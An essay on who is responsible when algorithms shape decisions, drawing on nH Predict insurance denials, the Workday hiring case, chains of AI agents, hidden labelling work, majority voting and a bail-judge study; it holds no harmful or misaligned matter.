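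The reply is convincing against Matthias's general claim, because a system can behave unpredictably even when its risk is well understood. The reply is less helpful when the deployer did not know the risk. If the vendor never told the bank that the model ignores the causes of bankruptcies, the bank did not knowingly accept the mistakes that result. The vendor may be to blame for not telling the bank, or the bank for not asking, but somebody has to establish which. The deployer is also an organisation, so even when it did accept the risk, it can be hard to say who within it did.

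### Many hands and accountability sinks

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about public officials, called this last difficulty the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a decision, it may be hard even in principle to say who is responsible for it. The problem can arise without any machines. Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996, and as Elish recounts, one of her examples was the Therac-25, where the number of programmers and executives involved obscured each person's part.

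Two problems arise here, and they need different remedies. Sometimes one person clearly deserves the blame but outsiders can't find out who it is, and better records would help. In other cases, each person would have a decent excuse even if the records were perfect. At the bank, the labeller followed her instructions, the model builder had no data on the causes of bankruptcies, the threshold setter used a reasonable price for vans, and the officer had only four minutes.

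Kroll and colleagues give a reason to look beyond these excuses. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, people in some of the many teams at NASA and its contractors knew that a rubber seal might fail, but the organisation did not act on what they knew. Similarly, the model builder knows about the missing causes, but the bank does not act on that knowledge. If nobody knows enough because of how the bank divided up the work, it is reasonable to question whoever divided it up.

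The writer Dan Davies adds that such a division can be convenient. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), he uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that hands a decision to a rule or procedure so that the affected person can't reach anyone able to change the decision. In one of his examples, employees of the airline KLM put 440 squirrels into a shredder at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in 1999 because the animals had arrived without the right papers. The employees were following a policy, and the people responsible for it weren't there to see what it meant in this case. Davies's main point is that a sink works by keeping the affected person's reaction from reaching anyone who could alter the rule, just as the credit-risk department never hears the groomer when she shouts at the loan officer.

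A front-line employee absorbs the blame in a crumple zone, but in an accountability sink he can pass it on by saying that the system decided. The same officer may do both in one afternoon, if he tells the groomer that the score was too low and then has to explain to his manager why a loan he approved last year went bad.

### A nursing-home stay of 16.6 days

A dispute over American health insurance shows how hard it can be to tell these situations apart. Medicare is the public insurance scheme for older people and some people with disabilities, and private insurers offer a version of it called Medicare Advantage. Many of these insurers have hired naviHealth, a company that manages patients' care after they leave hospital. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with six million others to estimate how long she will need to stay in a nursing home. Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated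 the algorithm in 2023 for the health-news outlet STAT, and their articles were a Pulitzer Prize finalist.

In 2019, Frances Walter, an 85-year-old who lived alone in Wisconsin, was in a nursing home with a shattered shoulder. The nH Predict tool estimated her stay at 16.6 days. Reviewers at naviHealth repeatedly referred to the estimate in their assessments, and a medical director there cited it when asserting that Walter had recovered enough to lose her coverage. Two days later, her insurer, Security Health Plan, issued the denial, and stopped paying on the seventeenth day. According to her medical notes, Walter could not dress, go to the bathroom or push a walker without help. More than a year later, after she had used up her savings, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars.

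Her file shows that a medical director gave the estimate as a reason, but it doesn't show that the director would have decided differently without it. It also shows nothing about UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, which bought naviHealth a year later, in May 2020.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing, describes how naviHealth handles a stay like Walter's under its ownership:

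1. nH Predict estimates the length of the stay.
2. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, uses the estimate to help set the dates for reviewing the case, though the coordinator has the last word on the schedule.
3. At each review, the coordinator either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director. Coordinators may not deny coverage.
4. The medical director, who is a physician, reviews the patient's records against Medicare's criteria and approves or denies.

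naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors. The formal arrangement looks generous to patients because coordinators can approve requests on their own but need a doctor to deny them.

STAT reported that performance targets made it much harder for coordinators to agree to longer stays. According to internal documents, naviHealth expected coordinators in 2022 to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the days that nH Predict had projected, and it tightened this to less than 1% for 2023. The company calculated the figure across all of a coordinator's patients, so under the 2023 target, patients projected to stay 100 days in total could stay for less than 101.

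This leaves coordinators very little room to extend a stay. One coordinator had 27 patients, and nH Predict had projected a 17-day stay for one of them. If all 27 had the same projection, their stays would total 459 days. The 3% target would allow about 14 extra days in total. The 2023 target of 1% would allow fewer than five, so keeping one patient five days longer would break it unless another went home early.

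Amber Lynch, a former coordinator, said naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, which included this target and paperwork deadlines. Families had screamed at her when payments stopped, and she had told them she was only a messenger and a physician made the final decision. But in 2021, when coordinators complained that one physician kept overruling their recommendations to continue care, a supervisor told them the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing".

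UnitedHealth denies that naviHealth uses the algorithm to refuse care or rewards employees for doing so. It told STAT that medical directors make every adverse decision using Medicare's criteria. A spokesperson said that the 1% target was one of several measures, that it was based on company-wide data, and that managers did not apply it to individual patients. In KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, another spokesperson said the predictions "are estimates only". UnitedHealth Group told the court that medical directors do not rely on nH Predict when they deny coverage.

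Even if all of this is true, the algorithm could still have a large effect. The estimate can influence when a coordinator reviews a case, and the target can influence whether she approves more days or refers the case to a doctor. A doctor who never looks at the estimate would then still be deciding cases that were referred partly because of it. This influence is much less certain than the existence of the targets. The company's explanations assume that the 1% target existed, but the evidence of its effect comes mainly from a few former employees, most of them anonymous, and Lynch had lost her job over the target.

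### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The estate of Gene Lokken, a patient, and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, seeking to represent everyone whose benefits the company denied because of nH Predict. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. He let two contract claims proceed because UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court will therefore have to decide who or what made the decisions, rather than whether any patient should have had more days in a nursing home.

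The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on what the developers wanted nH Predict to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce records of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors, along with documents from the company's internal AI Review Board. It does not have to produce the source code. The required records are sensible places to look, because the code would show how nH Predict arrives at a figure such as 17 days but not what happened to a coordinator who allowed 22 days.

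UnitedHealth had objected to naming everyone involved in notices that ended coverage, because there were thousands of them. The order also cites a Senate investigation's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is suggestive, but the company introduced new reviewers and a new algorithm together, so the rate alone can't show which caused it.

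One of the plaintiffs' theories is that customers overpaid, because a plan without the promised review is worth less than they paid for it (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). UnitedHealth asked to add a "filed-rate" defence, which is roughly that courts should not second-guess prices a company has filed with its regulator. Magistrate judge Elkins allowed this on 1 September and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). Her May timetable had set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for asking the court to certify a class and December 2027 for trial readiness (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026), but the September changes may delay both. The court has not yet decided whether nH Predict took the place of physicians.

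If STAT's account is right, the case supports Elish and Davies much better than Matthias. Lynch faced the families' anger and lost her job, as an operator in a crumple zone might. She could also tell the families that someone else had decided, as an employee in an accountability sink does. But the trouble came from someone at naviHealth choosing 3% for 2022 and 1% for 2023, when they could have chosen 10%, and not from a machine whose behaviour nobody could predict.

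### Who rejected Derek Mobley?

Hiring software also raises the question of whether the employer or the software vendor is responsible for a decision. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs at employers that used screening software from the vendor Workday and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1.50 am, less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination in a federal court in California.

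Workday argues that it only supplies software and that the employers who use it made the decisions, since they choose what to look for and whom to hire. The employers aren't defendants in the case and have not had to give their side. An employer could say that it never chose to reject Mobley, since no one on its staff saw his application, and that only the vendor knows why the software ranked him low.

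American law already prevents some loss of responsibility. An employer can be liable for a screening method that disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if it did not intend to discriminate. Liability for intentional discrimination is harder to assign. If a vendor secretly built its software to reject graduates of historically Black colleges, an employer that used it unknowingly would not have intended to discriminate, and the vendor would not be the employer. If the law applied only to employers, nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination.

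In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected Mobley's claim that Workday was an employment agency, but let him argue that it was the employers' agent. He alleged that employers had delegated to Workday their own staff's former job of rejecting some applicants and passing others on. If the software takes part in the decision this way, the vendor can be liable too, and the employer does not escape liability by delegating the task. In May 2025 Lin let the age-discrimination claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. In July 2025 she held that the collective action also covered applicants whom employers had screened with HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired. None of these rulings settles whether the software discriminated against anyone.

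The agency theory is a useful answer to the problem of many hands because Lin's approach allows for two decision-makers and doesn't require the court to single out one. It is less useful for judging individuals inside either company, since holding Workday liable would not show which engineer, manager or recruiter deserved blame.

### Chains of AI agents

A 2026 paper in the journal *Digital Society* uses the term "responsibility cascade" in connection with chains of AI agents, in which one program acts on another's output. The loan desk could easily use such a chain. One agent might summarize the groomer's documents, another might turn the summary into a score, and a third might draft the recommendation. If the first agent left out the hospital bill, the officer could carefully read every word on his screen and never learn that the bill existed.

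Chains also make it harder to say that the deployer knowingly accepted the risk. Suppose each of the three agents handles 95% of files correctly, and their errors are independent. All three will then be right on only about 86% of files, so roughly one file in seven will contain a mistake. A bank that had checked each vendor's figure separately might believe it had accepted a risk of one in twenty. The true risk could be higher or lower than one in seven, because a later agent might treat an earlier mistake as fact or might correct it. Kroll and colleagues point out more generally that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. The bank would know its risk only if it had tested the whole chain, including the officer at the end.

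## The case that human judgement is hidden inside the system

Even if three AI agents handled the dog groomer's file one after another, people would have decided what each agent should look for, what counts as a default and which mistakes are worth fixing. Researchers who spend months watching people build and use such systems tend to stress this. They think it is misleading to ask whether the machine or the loan officer refused the loan, because the machine's share of the decision is largely other people's judgements, which are no longer attributed to anyone by the time "refuse" appears on the screen.

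### Invisible work

In *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (1999), the sociologists Susan Leigh Star and Anselm Strauss argued that whether work is visible depends on the observer's position and what they count as a sign of work. An employer may notice the clean floor but not the servant who cleaned it. A nurse works in plain sight, but much of what she does, such as noticing that a patient has gone quiet, may go unrecorded because everybody takes it for granted.

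The labeller at the bank's vendor is like the servant, because the bank depends on her labels but doesn't know she exists. The loan officer is more like the nurse, because his name is on the letter but nobody will know if he spends three of his four minutes thinking about the hospital bill. Star and Strauss also warned that when others can see work, they can monitor it. The manager's monthly sheet shows the loan officer's overrides, which the officer might well prefer to keep private.

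### Whose opinion is a 95% match?

When a model learns from examples, somebody has to supply the right answers. *Hiring Algorithms* (Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2019) describes how this worked at "MultiCo", a multinational company with more than 10,000 applicants a year for 100 graduate trainee places. The researchers observed recruitment there for seven months (726 hours) and held 50 formal and informal interviews. MultiCo had bought a tool from a vendor that promised to remove subjectivity and bias. To build the algorithm, 40 of the company's top performers played neuroscience games and answered questions on video. The algorithm then gave each candidate a percentage for how closely their traits matched those of the top performers.

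MultiCo had picked its top performers by their appraisal scores, and an appraisal is usually a manager's opinion of someone who works for them. The tool was therefore comparing candidates with people whom managers had rated highly. A 95% match looks like a measurement, but it does not show why the managers gave those ratings.

MultiCo's pilot also found that its assessors tended to choose extraverted candidates, although its top performers were less extraverted than the average employee. The HR managers concluded that the assessors were biased. They may have been right, but if managers wrote the appraisals used to identify top performers, the pilot was comparing managers' opinions of employees with assessors' opinions of candidates. The company assumed that the appraisals were correct and the assessors were wrong. It could have asked whether quiet employees got better appraisals because their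 managers found them easier to manage.

*When the Machine Meets the Expert* (Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2021) reports a two-year study of the developers of a hiring system at a large international organisation. The developers set out to get the recruitment experts "out the loop", since machine learning was supposed to find truths in the data that experts had missed. But the system also had to be useful to those experts. The developers went back and forth between excluding the experts' knowledge and including it, and settled on a practice that combined it with machine learning. Working closely with the technology had led both groups to reflect on how they produced knowledge. A single organisation can't show that every such project must end this way, but it gives buyers good reason to doubt a vendor who says that a system learned from data alone.

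### Bacteria too small to matter

The right answers also depend on categories, which are harder to notice because they seem to be part of the subject. In *What is Worth Seeing?*, Yrivarren and Domènech describe a negotiation over one such category. Yrivarren spent three days a week for seven months in the research department of a European company that automates microbiology laboratories. Its imaging system photographs culture plates, detects bacterial growth and sorts the plates into folders for laboratory technicians to confirm. The developers download old images together with the results the technicians clicked at the time, and the company judges its software against those results.

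At one client's laboratory, the software found microcolonies, specks of growth about a tenth of a millimetre across, on plates where the technicians had recorded nothing or only the main growth. The specks were really there, but the software counted as wrong because its results were measured against the technicians' clicks. The developers proposed having the software ignore specks below a set threshold, creating a folder for insignificant growth, or leaving the results as they were. Their manager thought the specks hardly mattered, telling Yrivarren that busy laboratories throw them out and that "no one pays attention to those unfortunate beasts".

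The client's laboratory manager refused to decide from PowerPoint slides and asked to handle the plates herself. The laboratory's engineer asked what a microcolony was. A young developer began, "A microcolony is a small colony", and the laboratory staff laughed. The developer explained that it was whatever the software identified as one from its size and colour.

They reached an agreement about a year later, after the laboratory had switched to a clearer type of plate, probably because new people were in charge of the project. Under the original rule, the software would ignore fewer than ten microcolonies if another bacterium dominated the plate. The final rule lets it ignore fewer than ten, but sends the plate to a person if another bacterium dominates. A technician who clears a folder of negative plates with one click applies a rule that took months of argument, and nothing on the screen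 shows that anyone disagreed.

The technicians, whose clicks had started the process, had little say in the result. The developers preferred to ask the senior microbiologist, partly because technicians rotate and don't always agree with one another. Yrivarren was at the supplier's offices, not in the laboratory, so it remains unclear whether the technicians had missed the specks or had seen them and thought them unimportant, which may not have been a mistake.

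The case also shows a limit to the argument about hidden judgement. The software detected growth that no technician had recorded, so its output was more than a copy of what people had already decided. The human contribution was deciding whether such growth mattered.

### Who decides what to predict?

Someone has to choose what a model will predict before anyone can choose a cut-off. In *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare*, Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka (2026) used over 100 hours of observation and 53 interviews to study an English programme to prevent falls among older people. They compared it with 22 other long-term studies and discussed the results with 15 practitioners. They found that managers often fix the prediction target early to suit their own priorities, such as long-term savings, and front-line staff then have to use the output for a different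 purpose. In child welfare, for instance, a tool may predict whether a family will come to the agency's attention again over the long term, while the caseworker needs to know whether the child is safe now.

When such a caseworker sets the score aside, she is disagreeing with the manager about the question, and the score contains only the manager's side. She may therefore look as if she is ignoring good evidence. Something similar happened at MultiCo, where HR began with a fixed threshold for rejecting candidates and later departed from it. Managers also overruled the tool's assessments, and the data scientists blamed the people using it. Umeå University's *AI and fairness* describes an HR department where managers' idea of fairness clashed with the one built into a hiring tool. The department kept selection automated and redesigned the tool. This may well have been sensible, but it also moved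 the managers' objections into the software, where a later user would see only the new output.

### Corrections that nobody records

People keep adding judgement after a system is in use. In *Dynamics of Data Work in AI Implementation Processes*, Schneidemesser, Schneiss and Heim studied two German organisations and found that introducing AI created extra data work, which the organisations couldn't outsource because it required inside knowledge. In hospitals, some of the extra work is checking the machine.

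Galsgaard and Buch, in *Sorting Out Agencies in AI-supported Radiological Work Practices*, studied two Danish hospital departments over 12 months in 2022 and 2023. They shadowed staff in 20 sessions of two to three hours and held 24 interviews with 14 people. At one hospital, software graded knee X-rays for osteoarthritis within 25 seconds, and a radiographer gave the patient the result. Radiographers are trained to take good images, and radiologists normally make the diagnosis.

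On a radiographer's first day with the system, a more senior colleague looked at the images and disagreed with the software's finding of osteoarthritis. A senior radiologist agreed with the colleague, and the patient went for an MRI scan. The team running the project then considered having a person check every reading, but dropped the idea because it would defeat the purpose of saving staff time. They decided to keep the error "low-profile".

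The radiographer started taking an extra look at every X-ray anyway, and consulted a senior colleague when there was strong disagreement. None of this was part of the job. According to a manager, the radiographers decided what to do but did not assess the images. If the hospital later evaluates the software by counting patients who received a wrong grade, the software will get credit for any corrections the radiographers made.

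The radiographer also didn't know whether to tell patients that a diagnosis came from "we", "the radiologists" or the AI. Like the bankers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed, the radiographer had to explain a result that somebody or something else had produced. But the radiographer had also checked the result, so attributing it to the AI alone would have been slightly inaccurate.

Some corrections are difficult to put into words. For *Redefining intelligence*, Van Voorst (2025) did fieldwork in two Dutch and two Estonian hospitals. The Dutch dermatologists used an algorithm that seldom missed a skin cancer but raised many false alarms. One of them looked at an alarming score, zoomed in on the mole and said that something was off. He wanted to see the patient before acting, but couldn't say exactly why. None of the dermatologists could explain how they knew when to distrust the algorithm.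 Van Voorst thinks that doctor and algorithm form a single decision-making unit, partly because the doctors' feedback is used to improve the algorithm. If so, judgements that the doctors can't explain become data for the next version.

By contrast, at an Estonian laboratory Van Voorst visited, an AI searched blood samples for patterns linked to rare diseases. The doctors there described themselves as its overseers, but told her they trusted every result. None of them knew how the AI worked, and no person could have repeated its calculations. She could attend only one short meeting about the results, so may have missed some checking. But if her impression is right, the doctors added almost no judgement of their own, and the remaining human judgement came from whoever had chosen the data and built the model. Researchers therefore need to check each workplace for invisible work, since some have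 none.

Whether professionals can keep their part in a decision depends a good deal on who has power at work. Faulconbridge, Sarwar and Spring (2024), in *Accommodating Machine Learning Algorithms in Professional Service Firms*, studied English accounting and law firms using 80 interviews and more than 800 media documents from 2018 to 2020. Accountants were using machine learning to find risks in a company's records before an audit, and lawyers were using it to review and produce documents. The researchers found that professionals cooperated because they controlled how the algorithms entered their work and how the work changed. Senior professionals in such firms are also the owners and can block changes they dislike, which the Danish radiographers could not do. The interviews show how people described their work rather than how they did it, and they took place before chatbots could draft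 a client's advice from start to finish.

### How a judgement becomes a feature of the product

*Human In/Off the Loop*, a paper for the American Sociological Association's August 2026 meeting, argues that technology firms not only conceal human expertise but also reclassify it, so that a person's interpretation is treated as a property of the machine. If so, thanking the labellers would not be enough to fix the problem. The paper draws on 20 weeks of fieldwork and interviews at a data-annotation company in China and an AI start-up in the United States, over the summers of 2024 and 2025.

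At these firms, different teams in different places annotate, cross-check and calibrate the same item over several rounds. Somebody makes a judgement in each round, and the repetition makes the answers converge on a "standard" one, which then circulates as data rather than as anyone's interpretation. Engineers, founders and investors take this data as evidence of what the system can do by itself.

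Reclassification can therefore continue despite full disclosure. The start-up's investors may know that annotators exist and still take the annotators' agreement as a sign that the product is intelligent. *Ghostwork*, Arets's interview with the researcher Claartje ter Hoeven, reports that millions of people annotate, check and translate material for AI, and that those in Europe are often highly educated but usually work in poor conditions. Publishing their names would give them some credit, but it would not show which of them had thought a particular label was wrong.

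AI agents may hide colleagues' judgement from one another. *Nobody Did This* (Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) is about teams that use agents to draft, summarise and reconcile their ideas. It calls a contribution "witnessed" if colleagues saw it take shape as somebody's judgement and could challenge that person about it. When an agent rewrites each person's notes before anyone else reads them, or merges two opposing positions into one paragraph, colleagues don't get that chance. The paper calls the result "contribution dissolution".

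They also doubt that better records would solve the problem. A log can show that a loan officer prompted an agent, read its draft and accepted it, but not whether the main argument was his or whether he could defend it if the groomer objected, and he may not know himself. They cite research by Zindulka and colleagues in which workers often forgot where material had come from, and were least accurate about its source when people had done some steps and AI the others.

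*Nobody Did This* is a proposal for a workshop in October 2026 and contains no new data. The organisers plan to give participants a finished report, its drafts and a complete log of the agents' part in it, and to ask who had the central idea and whose position won in a disagreement. They say in advance that the log will offer no definitive answers. Since they are also inventing the materials, the exercise can illustrate their claim but hardly test it. In the acknowledgements, they claim full authorship and say that they made every planning and thematic decision without AI, but that they used Claude and Grammarly to refine the language and "streamline the structure". Yet elsewhere they warn that an agent asked to clean up a team's notes may restructure the argument and shift the credit for it. That probably did not happen here, but by their own reasoning a reader cannot check.

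### Were judgements easier to see before AI?

Human judgement could be hidden in organisations before they used AI, though people who complain that AI hides it sometimes write as if it used to be visible. MultiCo's HR team had to stop managers from rejecting candidates for a "lack of culture fit" when they couldn't explain what they meant. One manager admitted that he had turned against a candidate as soon as the man walked in, because of how he walked and spoke. Van den Broek and her colleagues present this as how things were before the tool, but they began observing only after its launch, so they probably saw it in the later stages of selection, which people still ran. The microbiology laboratory had rules that nobody had written down until the developers asked for them. A dermatologist who "just knows" would have been no easier to understand without a score on the screen.

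In these cases, introducing AI made some judgements more visible, at least for a while. Developers have to ask how the laboratory handles microcolonies before they can write a rule for them, and the answers may show that two technicians have been handling them differently for years. Some of the bank's judgements were also harder to see before AI. A loan officer in 1985 could have refused the groomer because he didn't like how she dressed, and written "credit history" on the letter.

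However, that officer had met the groomer and made up his mind about her. She could have asked to see him again, and his manager could have asked him to explain his reasoning. The labeller never saw the groomer's file and made no judgement about her. Years earlier, she had decided how to label somebody else's loan, and the system's calculation applied that decision to the groomer. Even if the bank tracked the labeller down, she could tell it nothing about the groomer.

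The argument that human judgement is still present inside the system is right about what goes into the score. But many judgements about other borrowers don't add up to a judgement about the groomer, and if the officer clicks without reading, nobody has made one. Older organisations were often bad at making people give reasons for a decision, but usually somebody had reasons for it.

### Three votes against two

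When several people label the same item, an organisation normally keeps the majority's answer and discards the rest. The discarded answers may be mistakes, or one of them may be the only correct answer, and the stored label does not show which.

Suppose the bank's vendor drops its rule for awkward loans and gives each of those files to five labellers. One file concerns a borrower who missed five payments, renegotiated and eventually repaid everything. Three labellers mark it "defaulted" and two mark it "repaid", so the vendor stores "defaulted".

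The two may simply have been careless, having skipped the page with the missed payments. If they labelled the file again next week, they would probably agree with the others. This is noise, and voting is a good remedy for it. If each labeller is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the probability that at least three out of five are right is

0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² ≈ 0.84.

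The majority is therefore right about 84% of the time, which is much better than any one of them.

But the two labellers in the minority may have read every page. Perhaps they used to work in a bank and know that a loan like this costs the lender very little. They would give the same answer next week and could explain it. The other three also have a reasonable case, since banking rules commonly treat a borrower as in default after ninety days without payment. All five then agree on what happened but disagree about what "defaulted" should mean, and more votes can't settle that.

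Whether the groomer gets her loan depends on who is right. Imagine that 100 old files resemble hers. In 86 of them the borrower repaid on time, in ten the borrower never repaid, and four are renegotiated loans like this one. If all four count as defaults, the default rate is 14% and the bank refuses her. If they count as repaid, the rate is 10%, which is below the 12% cut-off, and the bank approves her. But that cut-off assumes that a default costs $22,000, and the four renegotiated loans cost far less. For this use, the two dissenters were right, and the vote erased the information that would have got the groomer her loan.

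Keeping the split in the votes might not have changed the refusal either. If each of the four files counted as 60% of a default, in line with the votes, the rate would be 12.4%, and she would still be refused a van by less than half a percentage point. The bank needed the dissenters' reason, from which the threshold setter would have learned that her $22,000 didn't apply.

The vendor could tell carelessness from dissent by asking the labellers to repeat a file without seeing their earlier answers, asking the minority to explain themselves, or checking who disagrees with whom. Five people can form ten different pairs, so if all five are equally careless, the chance that the same two will be outvoted on the next file that splits three to two is one in ten. The chance that it happens on each of the next three such files is one in a thousand, and if it does, the vendor should consider whether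 those two know something the others don't. It is unclear whether companies will pay to keep these records.

Voting can even make things worse. If all five labellers have the same misleading instructions and are each right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 32% of the time. Voting also helps much less when people know one another's answers. At the other Danish hospital, two radiologists used to read each breast-screening image without knowing the other's conclusion. The hospital then let AI replace the first radiologist in low-risk cases. Before looking at the image, the second radiologist could now see from the name on the screen whether the first reader was the AI, and so whether the case was low-risk. One radiologist told Galsgaard and Buch about zooming in on the AI's markings to look for errors there instead of reading the whole image objectively. The two readings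 were no longer independent. The AI was sometimes the better reader, though. In one case it had marked a large tumour that two radiologists overlooked, and the woman had a further examination only because they had noticed something else in the same breast.

Disagreement can be useful even when it is only noise. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* presents a formal model in which an algorithm that learns from people's past decisions can remove their biases only if those decisions were noisy enough. Otherwise, it reproduces the biases or makes them worse. If the bank's officers had refused every applicant with a bankruptcy, for example, its records would contain no evidence that any of them could repay. When an officer approved one because he was in a good mood, the bank could find out whether that applicant repaid. In the paper's field experiment on hiring for white-collar jobs,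 candidates chosen by machine learning were 14% more likely to pass their interviews, though this measure of success still depended on the interviewers' opinions.

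## The case for keeping discretion only where it improves decisions

An economist could agree that the dog groomer's score reflects other people's judgements and still argue that a bank should let the loan officer override it only if his overrides improve the bank's decisions. They can do so when he has information the model lacks, such as the reason for a bankruptcy, or when he sees that a mistake on this file would do unusual damage. They make decisions worse when he is tired or prefers applicants who remind him of himself. Discretion allows both kinds of override, so the case for keeping it depends on which effect is larger.

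### Prediction and judgement

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) splits a decision into two tasks, prediction and judgement. Prediction uses known information to generate new information, such as the probability that a borrower will default. Judgement, in the paper's narrow sense, means working out how good or bad each action would be in each situation that might arise, which takes time and effort.

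Their example is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment that may be fraudulent. To see how the two tasks combine, suppose that refusing an honest customer costs the bank $10 in goodwill and paying a thief costs it $200. The bank should then refuse whenever the probability of fraud is above 10/210, or about 5%. If the refusal would leave the customer stranded abroad and cost $100 in goodwill, the cut-off rises to 100/300, or about 33%. The bank should therefore refuse a payment with a 20% probability of fraud in the first case and approve it in the second, although the prediction is the same.

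The split also shows that the person who works out the payoffs need not handle the case. A machine might report that a mass in a patient's liver has a 33.3% chance of being malignant, but somebody must still weigh an unnecessary biopsy against a missed cancer. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether that should be a radiologist or someone further along the chain. At the groomer's bank, the threshold setter made this judgement for every applicant when she settled on $3,000 and $22,000. The officer can add something only if he can tell that those sums, or the 14%, are wrong for the groomer.

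In 2019, Agrawal and colleagues assumed that only people could do this second task, because an AI had no way to work out what people value. A language model can now make a decent guess at how much a stranded traveller minds, so this part of their account is dated, but somebody still has to decide whether that should affect the bank's decision.

### Who should have the last word?

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether an organisation should give final authority to a person or to software when the person's aims differ somewhat from the organisation's. Their model is abstract, but it fits the loan desk reasonably well.

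Suppose each file has one decision that is best for the bank and another that the officer prefers, perhaps because it means less paperwork. The software finds the bank's best decision with probability *E*. The officer finds what he needs to know with probability *e*, which he can raise by working harder. Whichever of them lacks authority reports any findings to the other. If only one finds an answer, that answer is therefore adopted regardless of who has authority, so authority matters only when both find one.

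Let the bank's best decision be worth 1 to it, the officer's favourite be worth α, which is at most 1, and a file on which nobody finds anything be worth 0. The bank can then expect:

- *e*α + (1 − *e*)*E* if the officer has authority
- *E* + (1 − *E*)*e*α if the software has authority

For any given *e*, the second is larger by *eE*(1 − α), which is never negative. If the officer worked equally hard either way, the bank would have no reason to give him the final decision. But he works less when the software can overrule him, because his findings then affect the decision only on files where the software finds nothing. Athey and colleagues compare this drop in effort to falling asleep at the wheel.

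For example, suppose α is 0.8, the officer values the bank's best decision half as much as his own favourite, and his effort *e* reduces his payoff by *e*²/2. He then chooses *e* = 1 − *E*/2 if he has authority and *e* = 1 − *E* if he doesn't.

| Software's success rate (*E*) | Officer's success rate with authority | Officer's success rate without it | Bank's payoff if the officer has authority | Bank's payoff if the software has it |
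|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 0.725 | 0.700 |
| 70% | 65% | 30% | 0.765 | 0.772 |
| 90% | 55% | 10% | 0.845 | 0.908 |

With mediocre software the bank does better by leaving the officer in charge, and with good software it should take the decision away from him. (The working paper also prints a shortcut for comparing the two, but it turns the ratio of the efforts upside down, so these figures come from its basic equations.)

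By the same equations, this officer would find the answer every time if he had no software, and the bank would get 0.8. That is more than it gets from either arrangement when the software works half the time, because the bank loses more from his reduced effort than it gains from the software. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may sensibly choose a less reliable system than it could have, or even an "antagonistic" one, whose choices the officer dislikes so much that he works harder to avoid them.

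This is theory, with no data on how hard anyone works, and its only standard is what the bank wants. An officer who would approve the groomer out of sympathy counts as misaligned in the same way as one who would refuse her because of her accent.

### Sixty-two bail judges

The bail study by Angelova and colleagues is unusually well suited to testing whether people with discretion improve on a model. A bail judge decides whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail until the case ends. In the large mid-Atlantic US city studied, the law lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for something new. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm added up points for factors such as age and past convictions, then recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to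 release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

A judge who releases more people may see more misconduct even if she assesses risk very well. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

However, some of those people were in jail, and nobody knows what they would have done outside it. The court's rota made it possible to estimate this. Which judge a defendant got depended on the shift, so judges on similar shifts saw similar defendants. The estimate works as follows:

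1. Take all defendants with scores at or below some cut-off.
2. For each judge, plot the share of them she released against the misconduct rate among those she released.
3. Draw a line through the judges' points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. Its height there estimates the misconduct rate if all of these defendants had gone home.
4. Repeat this for other cut-offs, to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

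The third step requires guessing how the defendants whom judges detained would have behaved, but the extrapolation is fairly short because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score. Angelova and colleagues also extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge, then allowed for the best and worst possible behaviour among the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm, compared with 90% in the main analysis.

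On average, the judges' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's would have been. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. This estimate is much less certain than the 90% estimate, with a standard error of 14 points rather than 6. Among the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% missed court or were rearrested. Based on the line, the rate would have been an estimated 14.7% if judges had released everyone, which would mean that they were jailing people who were safer than average. But the 1.2-point gap is only slightly larger than the estimate's standard error of one point, so it may not be real.

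### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. The better and worse judges overrode it about equally often, and for defendants who looked alike on the factors it used, so the better judges didn't succeed by deferring more. Experience, gender and political affiliation didn't predict who did well, but former police officers did worse.

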